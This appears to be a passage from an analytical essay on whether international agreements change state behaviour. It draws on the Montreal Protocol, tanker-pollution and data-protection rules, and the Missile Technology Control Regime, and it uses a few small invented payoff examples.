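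Among real treaties, they pointed to SALT II, the 1979 American–Soviet arms agreement. It limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly in line with both sides' plans. They thought the Montreal Protocol was shallow too. They wrote that most of the cuts in CFC emissions had come before ratification, and quoted the economist Scott Barrett's view that the Protocol may not have produced much more net benefit than states would have achieved separately.

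The main statistical support came from *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997), which examined national cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the Protocol's required reductions took effect. Economists call the ozone layer a pure public good because every country benefits from its protection, whoever pays. Countries acting separately may still pay for some protection, and richer ones would be expected to pay more. Murdoch and Sandler therefore tested whether cuts rose with national income, after allowing for differences in how much countries wanted protection. They found that cuts did rise with income, almost linearly, and concluded that this was consistent with each country acting in its own interest.

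An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), applied the same procedure to the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions in Europe. Countries behaved differently there, perhaps because sulphur falls more heavily in some places than in others. The method therefore does not make every treaty look like a record of what countries were already doing.

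The result for CFCs is still weak evidence that the treaty had no effect. Rich countries generally used more CFCs, so early compliance with the Protocol's uniform percentage cuts would also have cut more tonnes there. Governments and firms had known since September 1987 that limits were coming, so the treaty may have been the reason for cuts made in 1988, before the limits took legal effect.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, also showed that many of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps. These estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP, and filling the gaps this way seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with UNEP's figures, he rejected a positive, linear relationship between the two. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure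 public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had been responding to the original figures, which came from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. That is a reasonable defence of a model of what governments thought they were doing, but measuring how much they actually cut requires the most accurate figures, even if they came later.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperative and non-cooperative management. They concluded that the Montreal Protocol did more than codify what states would have done separately. Their result depends on a projection of emissions without cooperation, which no later measurement can check.

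### Production before the treaty

If countries expect a treaty to require cuts from a baseline year, they have a reason to raise production beforehand. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2005) tests whether CFC producers did this. It uses annual figures for the United States from 1958, but has to treat the other reporting producers, mainly in the European Community and Japan, as one group. It estimates how much each side raised its output when the other made one more tonne, allowing for national income and the price of oil, a raw material for CFCs.

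| Period | Extra US output per extra tonne elsewhere | Extra output elsewhere per extra US tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 1975–1982 | 0.61 | 1.69 |
| 1983–1987 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

American producers became less responsive to their rivals after 1974, while their rivals became more responsive to them. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that these changes added about 200,000 tonnes to world production in the years just before the Protocol, roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made. If foreign producers were trying to secure a larger baseline, they must have expected the treaty to restrict them rather than just record their existing plans.

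But nearly all the change had happened by 1982, before negotiations on binding limits began. The estimate of 200,000 tonnes compares 1983–1987 with the years before 1975, so it includes this earlier shift, which probably had more to do with the American aerosol ban. The study also has only 30 annual observations, and Auffhammer and colleagues concede they may have misspecified the model. Even if they are right about the motive, a larger baseline would have made the Protocol less demanding than it looked. A plant that raises its output from 100 to 110 before a 50 per cent cut can make 55 afterwards instead of 50.

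Their production figures are more useful against the claim that most cuts came before ratification. World output of the two main CFCs grew by an average of 6.15 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987, which almost reversed the earlier cuts by the time of the Protocol.

### Patents and stricter limits after 1987

Research on substitutes gives better evidence that conduct changed after the Protocol. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) argues that the treaty increased scientific work and invention on them. She counted US patents mentioning any of 14 possible substitutes. For comparison, she used 28 other industrial chemicals from a US list of hazardous air pollutants, which were unrelated to ozone but had followed similar trends before 1987.

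There were few patents on the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not growing. Dugoua estimates that from 1988 to 1992 each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the earlier average of 5.4. This method counts a patent more than once if it mentions several substitutes, so she also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and compared them with a weighted mix of other chemicals that matched their earlier trend. This gave 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 per cent.

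Dugoua also used the patents to examine the European suspicion that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. A firm with finished inventions would have hurried to patent them before a competitor did once the treaty created a market. She found only a gradual rise in the months after September 1987, with no sudden jump. DuPont and Allied, another American producer, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start on part of the technology. Patents also rose for most of the substitutes that had only industrial uses, so consumer pressure probably does not explain the increase.

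It is harder to separate the Protocol's effect from that of other government action. Dugoua's estimate includes the effects of ratification, the 1990 and 1992 amendments, and the national laws that carried them out, compared with a world in which states took only limited action on their own. But the EPA was under a court deadline and might have regulated without a treaty. That would have encouraged some of the same research, since American companies and inventors held about 60 per cent of the patents.

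Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 replaced the 50 per cent cut agreed in 1987 with a complete phase-out and covered more chemicals. Barrett's 1994 model implies that large agreements form only when cuts are cheap, which is also when states would make them alone. Dugoua replies that the cost of cutting can fall as firms learn. A shallow first agreement could therefore lead to a deeper one. In the worked example, research that reduced the cost of C's cut from 12 to 9 would make that cut worth including in a later treaty.

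The evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss also strengthened the case for further cuts in every country, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some of the later tightening would probably have happened even if firms had learned nothing from meeting the 1987 limits.

The Protocol's trade restrictions are harder to reconcile with the codification argument. Downs and colleagues' reasoning implies that a treaty requiring little should need little enforcement, yet the negotiators threatened countries that stayed out with the loss of export markets. Barrett himself later suggested that these measures had solved the enforcement problem. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another and rejected the hypothesis that they were free riding, or leaving others to pay for a shared benefit.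 This could mean that the trade measures worked, or that joining cost so little that few countries were tempted to stay out.

### Four tests of causation

These studies mostly concern the Protocol's effects. One can judge whether national rules helped cause the Protocol by looking at the timing, the negotiators' documented reasoning, any text carried over from national law, and what would plausibly have happened without those rules.

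The timing suggests that the threat of new regulation did more than the 1978 ban to change American producers' position. They changed it eight years after the ban but only about two years after the lawsuit against the EPA. Mostafa Tolba, then head of UNEP, believed that this change led the United States to support a freeze and further cuts. The bans may also have contributed to international action by falling short. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) describes how countries came together to limit CFCs after national spray-can bans had proved inadequate and scientists had discovered the ozone hole.

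Documents written at the time are usually better evidence of reasoning than memoirs, because former negotiators may want to justify what they did. The strongest such document here is Shultz's letter warning of unilateral American controls. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) adds that economic arguments played a significant role in the administration's decision to lead.

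The memoirs suggest other causes. Benedick described the outcome as uncertain until the last minute and thought some lucky events mattered. One was that Britain's turn in the European Community's presidency ended, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium, all supporters of controls, to lead the Community's negotiations. Some people have also suggested that Reagan's own treatment for skin cancer influenced him. Tolba mentioned the European worry about American substitutes, but this is second-hand evidence, and much less material exists on European motives than on the debate in Washington.

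The Protocol shows little sign of borrowing text from earlier rules. It contains neither the American aerosol ban nor the European cap on capacity. It most resembles an earlier rule in its percentage cuts from a baseline year, which the Community had already applied to aerosols, but such cuts are too common to be strong evidence of borrowing. In August 1988 an American rule followed the treaty, when the EPA issued regulations to carry out the Protocol. The lack of borrowed text is evidence against the 1978 ban having been a model for the treaty, but not against the threat of regulation having influenced it, since the EPA had not yet written the rules that industry feared.

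It is hardest to judge what would have happened otherwise. Without the Clean Air Act and the lawsuit, American producers would probably have resisted limits for longer, as they had when the threat of regulation receded in the early 1980s. The discovery of the ozone hole might still have led to a treaty, perhaps a few years later. With the threat of regulation but no treaty, the United States would probably have restricted CFCs further on its own, so for that country the Protocol partly recorded a course it was already likely to take.

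The European Community would have been less likely to make the same cuts alone. The worked example suggests that a state might give up CFC aerosols for its own benefit because they were cheap to replace, but the Community had not done so. The example treats each state as a single decision-maker weighing national costs against national benefits, whereas producers strongly influenced policy in France, Italy and Britain. The Protocol therefore probably changed policy more in these countries than in the United States, even though their first cuts were cheaper.

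## Access to a large market in tanker safety and data protection

A rule on oil tankers can apply directly to foreign companies, unlike the American aerosol ban, which covered factories in the United States but not European CFC producers. If American ports turn away ships without certain equipment, a Greek owner has to install it or give up the American trade. This is market access pressure, the influence a state gains by making foreign firms meet its rules before they can sell or operate in its market.

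When only a state's own firms bear the cost of a rule, they complain that their competitors escape it. If the state makes compliance a condition of access to its market, foreign firms bear the cost too, so complaints also come from abroad. Foreign governments may then seek a common rule, either because they hope it will be milder or because their firms face conflicting national rules.

Suppose a new tanker costs 100 with a single hull and 112 with a double hull, and only one country requires double hulls. If access to that country's ports would add 20 to the ship's lifetime earnings, the owner will pay the extra 12. If it would add only 5, the owner will build a single-hulled ship and sail elsewhere. Owners who pay for double hulls must compete on every other route with ships that cost less, so some of them may come to favour a treaty requiring double hulls everywhere.

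### The California effect and the Brussels effect

California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them to keep Californian buyers. Other states later tightened their limits. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" and argued that it also works between countries. A manufacturer that already meets a strict standard abroad has less reason to fight it at home, and may gain if its local rivals have to meet it too. Vogel expected the effect to be strongest where the stricter jurisdiction has a large market, some of its own firms benefit from strict rules, and trade or shared institutions tie the countries closely.

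Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found some statistical evidence consistent with this effect in developing countries that export cars and components to places with stricter emission standards. This does not prove that exports led those countries to tighten their own standards, since countries that sell cars to Europe may resemble it in other ways.

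The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She set out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules spread through the market without governments having to negotiate. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators able to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and firms must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to maintain several. Bradford distinguishes this process from political agreement and from coercion by sanctions, according to a Columbia Law School news article about her work, also titled *The Brussels Effect*.

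Tankers only partly meet Bradford's last condition. An owner cannot change a ship's hull between voyages but can send double-hulled ships to one country and single-hulled ships to another.

Political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, studied 13 American laws that restrict imports to make other countries adopt conservation measures. The title refers to an old story in which Baptists and illegal liquor sellers both support a ban on legal sales, for very different reasons. In her cases, environmentalists wanted more protection and American firms wanted their foreign competitors to face the same costs. In her account, this unequal burden on American firms helps explain why the United States tries to spread its environmental rules. Her later book, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), argues that such efforts are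 most likely to succeed when the threat of import sanctions is credible and the United States is the dominant market for the country under pressure.

### The tanker protocols of 1978

Tankers once filled their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable, then pumped the oily water into the sea. They released about 1.35 million tons of oil a year in the 1970s, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *A Report to Congress* (1978). Tank cleaning and ballast water accounted for 80 per cent of this and accidents for 15 per cent.

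The Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972 required the Coast Guard to take its proposed tanker standards to international meetings first. If other countries did not adopt them, the Coast Guard had to impose them alone by 1 January 1976. Its head, Admiral Bender, explained this in a speech reported by Maritime Reporter (1973). He hoped to avoid acting alone because it might harm American commerce.

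In 1973 governments met at IMCO, the United Nations shipping agency that later became the International Maritime Organization (IMO), to draft MARPOL, a convention on pollution from ships. Despite the deadline, other governments defeated an American proposal for double bottoms, a second layer of steel under the cargo. The Coast Guard then based its own rules largely on the convention. Its design rule of January 1976 covered only new tankers above 70,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), although about 80 per cent of the tankers calling at American ports were smaller.

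On 15 December 1976 the *Argo Merchant*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground off Nantucket and lost about 27,000 tons of heating oil. Several other foreign tankers had accidents that winter. In *Oil Pollution of the Oceans Message to the Congress*, Carter (1977) announced rules, including a radar requirement, for all tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons that called at American ports, whatever their flag. He also called for an international conference that year and promised that the Coast Guard would board every foreign tanker at least once a year. Ships that failed inspection might lose access to American ports. In May the U.S. Coast Guard (1977) published detailed proposals that extended the radar requirement to every type of ship over 10,000 gross tons.

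The conference met in London in February 1978 and adopted two protocols, one to MARPOL and one to the convention on safety at sea.

| American proposal of 1977 | Result in February 1978 |
|---|---|
| Double bottoms on new tankers | Rejected. New crude oil carriers of 20,000 deadweight tons or more need separate ballast tanks, placed where they help protect the cargo |
| Separate ballast tanks on existing tankers | Weakened. Owners of large existing tankers may choose to wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater |
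| Backup radar | Two radars on tankers of 10,000 gross tons or more |
| Better emergency steering | Two steering control systems on tankers of 10,000 gross tons or more |

A minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *Oil Tankers* includes the rules for new ships and the steering and radar requirements. The conference copied the American size threshold for new tankers but removed the most expensive demands.

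Most shipping states had objected even to the milder equipment rules. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful washing and storage could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, concluded that these states agreed largely to avoid the costlier American proposal. His short teaching case does not document their reasoning, but the sequence of events is consistent with his conclusion. The states rejected double bottoms in 1973, then accepted a compromise in 1978 after the US President threatened to act alone.

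The United States accepted the weaker result. Its new rules, which Congress backed in the Port and Tanker Safety Act of 1978, were very similar to the London package, according to Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath*. American officials now considered double bottoms too expensive, so they might never have imposed them alone. The United States ratified the MARPOL protocol in 1980 (Kindt 1984, *Vessel-Source Pollution and the Law of the Sea*).

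Market size was probably only one of the reasons for the change since 1973. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) attributes the change to leadership passing from Britain to the United States, which had far more power over other states and cared more about the problem. But governments had also had more than fifteen years to see earlier rules fail.

### Double hulls, 1990–2002

In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Congress responded in August 1990 with the Oil Pollution Act, which required vessels carrying oil in bulk in American waters to have double hulls, which protect the sides as well as the bottom. The requirement applied to new ships at once and to existing ones on a timetable that began in 1995.

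The United States took the idea to the IMO in November 1990, three months after the act. Its proposal led to a draft of Regulation 13F, an amendment to MARPOL on new tankers, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995). Governments adopted it on 6 March 1992, along with Regulation 13G on existing ships. Some new rule might have followed without the American law, because the *Exxon Valdez* had made tanker safety a public concern in many countries, but the U.S. proposal makes the link to that law unusually clear.

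The other governments' main changes to the American plan were to give existing tankers a different timetable and to allow an alternative called the mid-deck design. A mid-deck tanker has double sides and a single bottom, with a horizontal deck partway up its cargo tanks. The oil below this deck presses outwards less strongly than the sea presses inwards, so if the bottom tears, water should flow in before much oil flows out.

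Maritime Reporter (1992) reported that the American delegation said it fully supported the principles of both regulations. But MARPOL amendments bind each party automatically unless it objects in time, and in December 1992 the United States declared that these amendments would not bind it without its express approval. It made a similar declaration about further amendments in February 2002, and MarineLink, a shipping news site, noted that the United States still had not approved the 1992 amendments.

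The act left the Coast Guard little room to compromise because it accepted only double hulls. Congress would have had to amend it before American ports could admit mid-deck ships. In Putnam's terms, the law had narrowed the range of agreements that the United States could ratify. The other states were still able to adopt a common rule without American consent, while the United States went on enforcing the 1990 act in its ports.

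International rules also influenced American ones. The Coast Guard used hull dimensions consistent with Regulation 13F, and in 1995 it changed its definition of cargo tank length to match MARPOL's. It could not do the same for the definition of oil, which in American law included vegetable oil.

American law could keep a single-hull tanker out of American trade, but its owner could still use it elsewhere. The treaty's Regulation 13G forced single-hull tankers in international trade to retire by the age of 30. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reports that only 4 per cent of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1990, so the requirement for new ships went beyond existing practice. The retirement rule was probably less demanding, since owners had usually scrapped tankers before they reached 30. The council estimated the extra cost of replacing and operating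 the world fleet at $30 billion over 20 years, or about 10 cents a barrel.

### Data laws and the fear of blocked transfers, 1970–1981

No country's data law had this kind of influence in the 1970s. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, but it covered only the state's public authorities. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 also covered private companies. Anyone who kept a computer file on individuals needed a licence from a new Data Inspection Board, and the board's permission to send the data abroad for processing.

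West Germany's 1977 federal law made many companies appoint their own data protection officers but had no general licensing requirement. It covered some paper files, whereas Sweden's law covered only computerised ones. France created a national commission in January 1978 and allowed the government to require authorisation for transfers of data abroad. The laws of Norway, Denmark and Austria protected information about companies as well as people.

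These differences were awkward for a bank or airline with offices in several countries and one central computer. Some governments restricted exports of personal data because a firm could otherwise escape the law by processing its files elsewhere. The Swedish board, for example, stopped a health authority from sending personal details to a British firm that was to make its plastic cards, because Britain had no data protection law. Refusals were rare, but companies could not be sure which transfers would be refused next. American officials and computer companies also suspected that Europeans were using privacy rules to protect their own computer industries.

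The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, set up an expert group in 1978 under the Australian judge Michael Kirby. Its members adopted the group's guidelines in September 1980. The eight principles in the guidelines include limiting the collection of data and letting people see and correct their records. Members should also avoid restricting data transfers to one another. The main exception is where the receiving country does not yet substantially follow the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding and leave room for self-regulation. This suited the United States, which had no general privacy law for private firms.

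The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the European Community, opened Convention 108 for signature in January 1981. The convention contained similar principles, but its parties had to put them into domestic law. In return, a party could not normally block transfers of personal data to another party on privacy grounds alone, although it could still restrict transfers of special categories of data if the other country lacked equivalent rules.

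The convention entered into force in 1985 after five ratifications, including those of Sweden, France and West Germany. It largely restated policy that these three already had. It changed more in Britain, where the government had put off legislation for years. Ministers argued that British firms might lose business if other countries refused to send them data, and Parliament passed a Data Protection Act in 1984. Britain ratified the convention three years later. Ratification did not guarantee that a state would keep its promise, since Spain was among the first five parties but had no general data protection law until 1992.

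On tanker safety, other governments bargained over how much to accept of a demand from one country with a very large market. On data protection, Sweden had about eight million people and could not have made the world adopt its licensing system. Each country with a data law could make transfers harder for the others, so they agreed to a minimum level of protection in exchange for freer transfers. Neither data agreement copied a single national law. Pressure over market access is therefore a better explanation for Britain's decision to legislate than for the content of the agreements, which owed more to principles that several countries already shared.

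### Compliance without an agreement

Pressure over market access can also make a treaty unnecessary. In 1989 Fiat's French subsidiary wanted to send staff records to Italy, which had no data protection law. The French data protection commission insisted on a contract in which the parent company promised to protect the records to French standards. Fiat signed, and the transfer could go ahead without negotiation between the two governments. Italy did not pass a general data protection law until 1996.

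A firm may go further and apply the strict rule everywhere. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection regulation to its consumer customers worldwide. Other countries can also copy such a law without pressure from their firms. Bradford pointed out in an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit that EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, which makes them easy for countries with fewer regulators to adopt. In each case the first state gets much of what it wants without making concessions. Firms that have already paid to meet one global standard may have little reason to ask for a treaty, unless competitors that avoid the strict market can undercut them.

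Governments still need an agreement when the harm comes from firms that do not use their market. On 16 March 1978, a month after the London conference, the *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. The ship met all international safety requirements then in force. Stricter rules for French ports would not have applied to it, because it was bound for Rotterdam.

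## Agreement among suppliers and the Missile Technology Control Regime

A large market gives a state influence over foreign firms that want to sell there, but little over what those firms sell elsewhere. The dangerous sales of missile technology are usually to buyers elsewhere, and if one supplier refuses, a rival can make the sale. Governments that restrict sales of advanced AI chips face a similar problem. One response is a supplier arrangement, in which the few states that make a technology agree to limit its export on common terms.

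Suppose two states can each make a guidance unit that a third state wants for a missile. The order is worth 10 to whichever state wins it. If the buyer gets the unit, each supplier loses security worth 15 because of the missile. If both are willing to sell, each has an even chance of winning the order.

| One supplier's choice | Result if the other refuses | Result if the other is willing to sell |
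|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −15 |
| Sell | −5 | −10 |

Each supplier does best if both refuse to sell, but if it expects the other to sell, it loses less by selling too. Neither needs the threat of punishment to keep a promise to refuse, as long as it is confident that the other will do the same. A shared list of restricted goods and prompt notice of refusals may be enough to give them that confidence.

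Now suppose the missile would harm the second supplier by only 6, perhaps because that supplier is further from the buyer. It gains 4 by selling when the first refuses, and it does better by selling than by refusing, whatever the first does. Sharing information will not stop it from selling, so the first supplier has to threaten it with a loss of more than 4 or offer it something worth more than 4.

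### American controls from 1964 to 1982

The United States first restricted missile technology to keep it from an ally, France. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) was a top-secret White House order to withhold anything that would significantly help France build its own nuclear warheads or the missiles to carry them. It covered commercial sales, exchanges between governments, and help that reached France through third parties. The State and Defense Departments had to write technical guidance for the agencies that controlled exports. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk explained that officials should take equal care not to deny France things that would not help its nuclear forces.

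In 1970 the Pentagon still regarded the memorandum as the main barrier to helping France with ballistic missiles, according to the archive summary of Packard (1970), *Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard to Kissinger*. A document published by the State Department shows that officials cited it in the mid-1970s, when they hesitated to license an advanced American computer for France. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how President Nixon had by then secretly begun to help the French programme. A president could reverse the policy without asking Congress or telling the officials enforcing it.

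The US State Department licensed exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 1972 a separate directive banned exports of technology for space launchers, the rockets that put satellites into orbit, but the United States offered to launch other countries' satellites at cost. In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could still assemble American missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences (quoted in Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*).

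American officials grew more concerned as Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India worked on rockets and, the officials suspected, nuclear weapons. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978 and India tested a space launcher in 1980. These programmes relied on parts and expertise from a few industrial countries, including the United States.

On 30 November 1982 President Reagan signed directive NSDD-70, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). It cancelled the 1964 memorandum and replaced a policy aimed at France with one that covered most of the world. Departments had to refuse exports that would contribute to a foreign strategic missile programme, although the President could exempt friends and allies such as Britain. Departments could generally approve dual-use equipment for a clearly civilian purpose if it would help a missile programme only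 marginally.

To address undercutting by other suppliers, Reagan also ordered officials to find out what missile technology was available abroad and to seek those suppliers' cooperation in limiting it. When officials reviewed a licence, they had to consider whether the buyer could get the same item from another country, so that they could hold talks with that country.

### Negotiations among the seven, 1982–1987

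The United States approached Britain first, in late 1982 or early 1983. France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan soon joined, and all seven met for the first time in June 1983. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites the Canadian government's explanation that the talks were for major suppliers. Yet the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles, was not invited. American officials said it was simpler to begin with close allies. Bowen thinks a more likely reason is that they expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, because missile sales brought it money and political influence.

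The main first-hand account is Richard Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). Speier worked at the Pentagon on the negotiations. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American policy on the regime, admits in the foreword that the study reflects its author's perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". A former State Department officer gives its side in a blog post, *MTCR* (2018), but the officer changed jobs before the talks ended and wrongly places the agreement after Reagan's presidency.

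According to the officer, State Department staff were already considering a missile agreement under President Carter. They had in mind something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have given up the right to nuclear weapons while five keep them. Under Reagan, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for export controls, wanted a very restrictive missile treaty. The other six governments objected that it would offend developing countries that already considered the NPT discriminatory. Perle was also pressing them for tougher enforcement in COCOM, a committee that coordinated Western controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, and they did not want another forum in which he could do the same. They were more willing to consider a suppliers' group like those for nuclear exports.

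*A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, Speier's essay from the mid-1990s, defends the informal arrangement on its merits. A treaty needs rules clear enough to enforce, but the same component may suit both an anti-tank missile and a long-range one, so officials need room for judgement. A body like COCOM would have used a great deal of staff time on trade that was mostly acceptable. A treaty would also have taken longer to negotiate. The missile talks took more than four years, compared with about seven for the NPT and more than ten for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

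These are sensible reasons, but Speier was arguing against new proposals for a missile treaty, and his own superior had once wanted one, if the officer is right. The partners' resistance probably ruled out a treaty in the 1980s, whatever its merits.

Space launchers caused the longest dispute. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, so the United States wanted the same controls on launchers and missiles. Members of the European Space Agency made rocket parts in different countries, assembled them in Europe and launched the finished rocket from South America, and they did not want export licences to slow this down. The Americans needed about 18 months to persuade all six partners. The final guidelines apply the same controls to launchers and missiles, but state that they are not meant to hinder national space programmes or international cooperation in space,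 as long as these could not contribute to nuclear delivery systems. Almost any launcher programme could contribute, so this wording left the disagreement partly unresolved.

The seven reached a consensus in March 1985 and agreed to apply the controls before announcing them. According to Ozga, France then held up the announcement to seek American concessions on the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France was testing nuclear weapons. On 16 April 1987 the seven exchanged diplomatic notes and released the guidelines. The notes recorded a common policy but created no treaty obligations. France, Italy and West Germany did not issue a formal statement that they were taking part.

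Ozga, drawing on the analyst Aaron Karp, describes the regime's original restrictions as "virtually identical" to existing American ones. This similarity and Reagan's directive to approach other suppliers are strong evidence that American policy shaped the arrangement. The directive less clearly caused the negotiations, since officials had been considering an agreement two years earlier. The directive and the diplomacy look more like two parts of one plan. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, borrowed far less from national law, and its negotiation owed much to a change in industry's position.

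The regime largely codified what the United States was already doing, but the other members had to extend their controls from munitions to dual-use goods. The arrangement was also meant to stop any member from gaining a commercial advantage over the rest.

### How the arrangement works

The guidelines divide exports into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. It also covers their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, so they rarely approve them, and only with binding assurances from the buyer's government about their use. They do not authorise exports of factories for making Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive and mostly dual-use items, including propellants, structural materials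 and navigation instruments. Governments decide on these case by case.

The negotiators chose 500 kilograms because a country's first nuclear warhead was likely to be crude and heavy. They based the 300-kilometre range on distances in compact regions such as the Middle East. The two thresholds have to apply together, because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. China's M-11 had a stated range of 280 kilometres, just below the limit. American officials argued that with a lighter warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry more than 500 kilograms, which would put it in Category I. Chinese leaders disagreed.

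Members of the regime tell one another when they refuse an export licence. Before another member approves an essentially identical export to the same customer, it has to consult the member that refused. The Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) calls this the "no undercut" policy. The second member can still approve the sale, because each government makes its own final decision. Suppose Germany refuses a firm a licence to export a navigation system because the buyer runs a missile project. A French official who receives an application to sell that buyer the same system learns of the refusal and has to explain any plan to approve the sale.

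One early refusal concerned missile equipment for Pakistan that American officials treated as a Category I export. A short summary of the file, *Pages 12-14 from FCO 46-7508* (2023), comes from British Foreign Office records, which suggests that the US government told the British government about the decision.

In the regime's first 29 months, the United States denied 29 licences, while the other members together reported 13 denials. These figures exclude sales for which exporters never applied for a licence. According to the Department of Commerce, exporters seldom apply if informal discussions suggest that officials will refuse.

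### Enforcement by one member

The arrangement has no inspectors or penalties, and its meetings are secret. When a British MP asked about the members' first policy meeting, held in Rome in 1988, a minister gave the date and the subject but said the details were confidential (Hansard (1988)).

Enforcement soon proved weak in the case of the Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, but American intelligence concluded that Egypt and Iraq were each to receive 200 missiles. In 1987 American and British officials accused SNIA-BPD, an Italian company, of supplying technology for the rocket. The United States blocked sales of American technology to the company until Italy dealt with the complaint, and Italian authorities later charged nine former employees with illegal exports. German firms were also involved,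 as were suppliers in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined the regime.

France tested the guidelines' wording on space programmes in 1989, when it planned to sell Brazil the technology for its Viking rocket engine. American officials protested that Brazil had turned civilian rockets into weapons before. The French embassy replied that the guidelines expressly allowed such a transfer with adequate safeguards. France had at first seemed ready to drop the deal, but reconsidered when China, which was outside the arrangement, began making offers to Brazil. The Bush administration eventually persuaded France not to approve the transfer.

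These cases led the US Congress to pass a sanctions law in November 1990, over the administration's objections. It required the government to penalise American and foreign companies that took part in transfers the regime prohibited. Senator Richard Lugar and a Pentagon official, Henry Sokolski, had warned that other members might stop sharing information about their own companies if doing so could lead to American sanctions. In the invented example, losing that information would have damaged the confidence that mutual refusal depends on. Congress partly addressed this concern by exempting exports that another member government had authorised, unless the exporter had used fraud. The exemption may also have made membership more attractive, because a company with a licence from a member state was usually safe from sanctions.

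In December 1990 the administration introduced a catch-all control. American firms needed a licence to export any product, even one not on a control list, if they knew it was going to a missile project of concern. The Commerce Department had resisted this as an unequal burden on American firms. The administration then pressed the regime's other members to adopt similar controls. The European Union and Australia did so in 1995, Japan in 1996, Argentina in 1997 and Russia in 1999. By 2001 all but a few members had them.

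### Wider membership and China's pledge

Spain joined in 1989, and 14 more countries had followed by January 1993. The Bush administration particularly wanted every member of the European Community to join before the Community removed its internal trade barriers at the end of 1992. Otherwise a German company could have shipped a controlled item freely to a member country without the rules, and a buyer could have exported it from there.

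Other governments accepted the guidelines under pressure. Israel did so after the United States threatened sanctions over its missile work with South Africa and hinted that other Israeli companies might lose American defence business. The Soviet Union promised in June 1990 to follow the guidelines, but its space agency then agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions and made Russia's access to the satellite launch market depend on ending the deal. A summary of a British embassy letter, *Pages 94-96 from FCO 46-8067* (2023), suggests that Soviet officials had been willing to endorse "export guidelines" but preferred not to name the regime. American officials apparently found the ambiguity convenient because they were wary of letting Moscow into the regime's inner workings.

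In 1993 the Clinton administration began to rely more on inducements. A new member that gave up offensive long-range missiles could keep its civilian space rockets and receive launcher technology from other members. Argentina joined that year, Russia in 1995, and Brazil and South Africa by 1997. The regime now has 35 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

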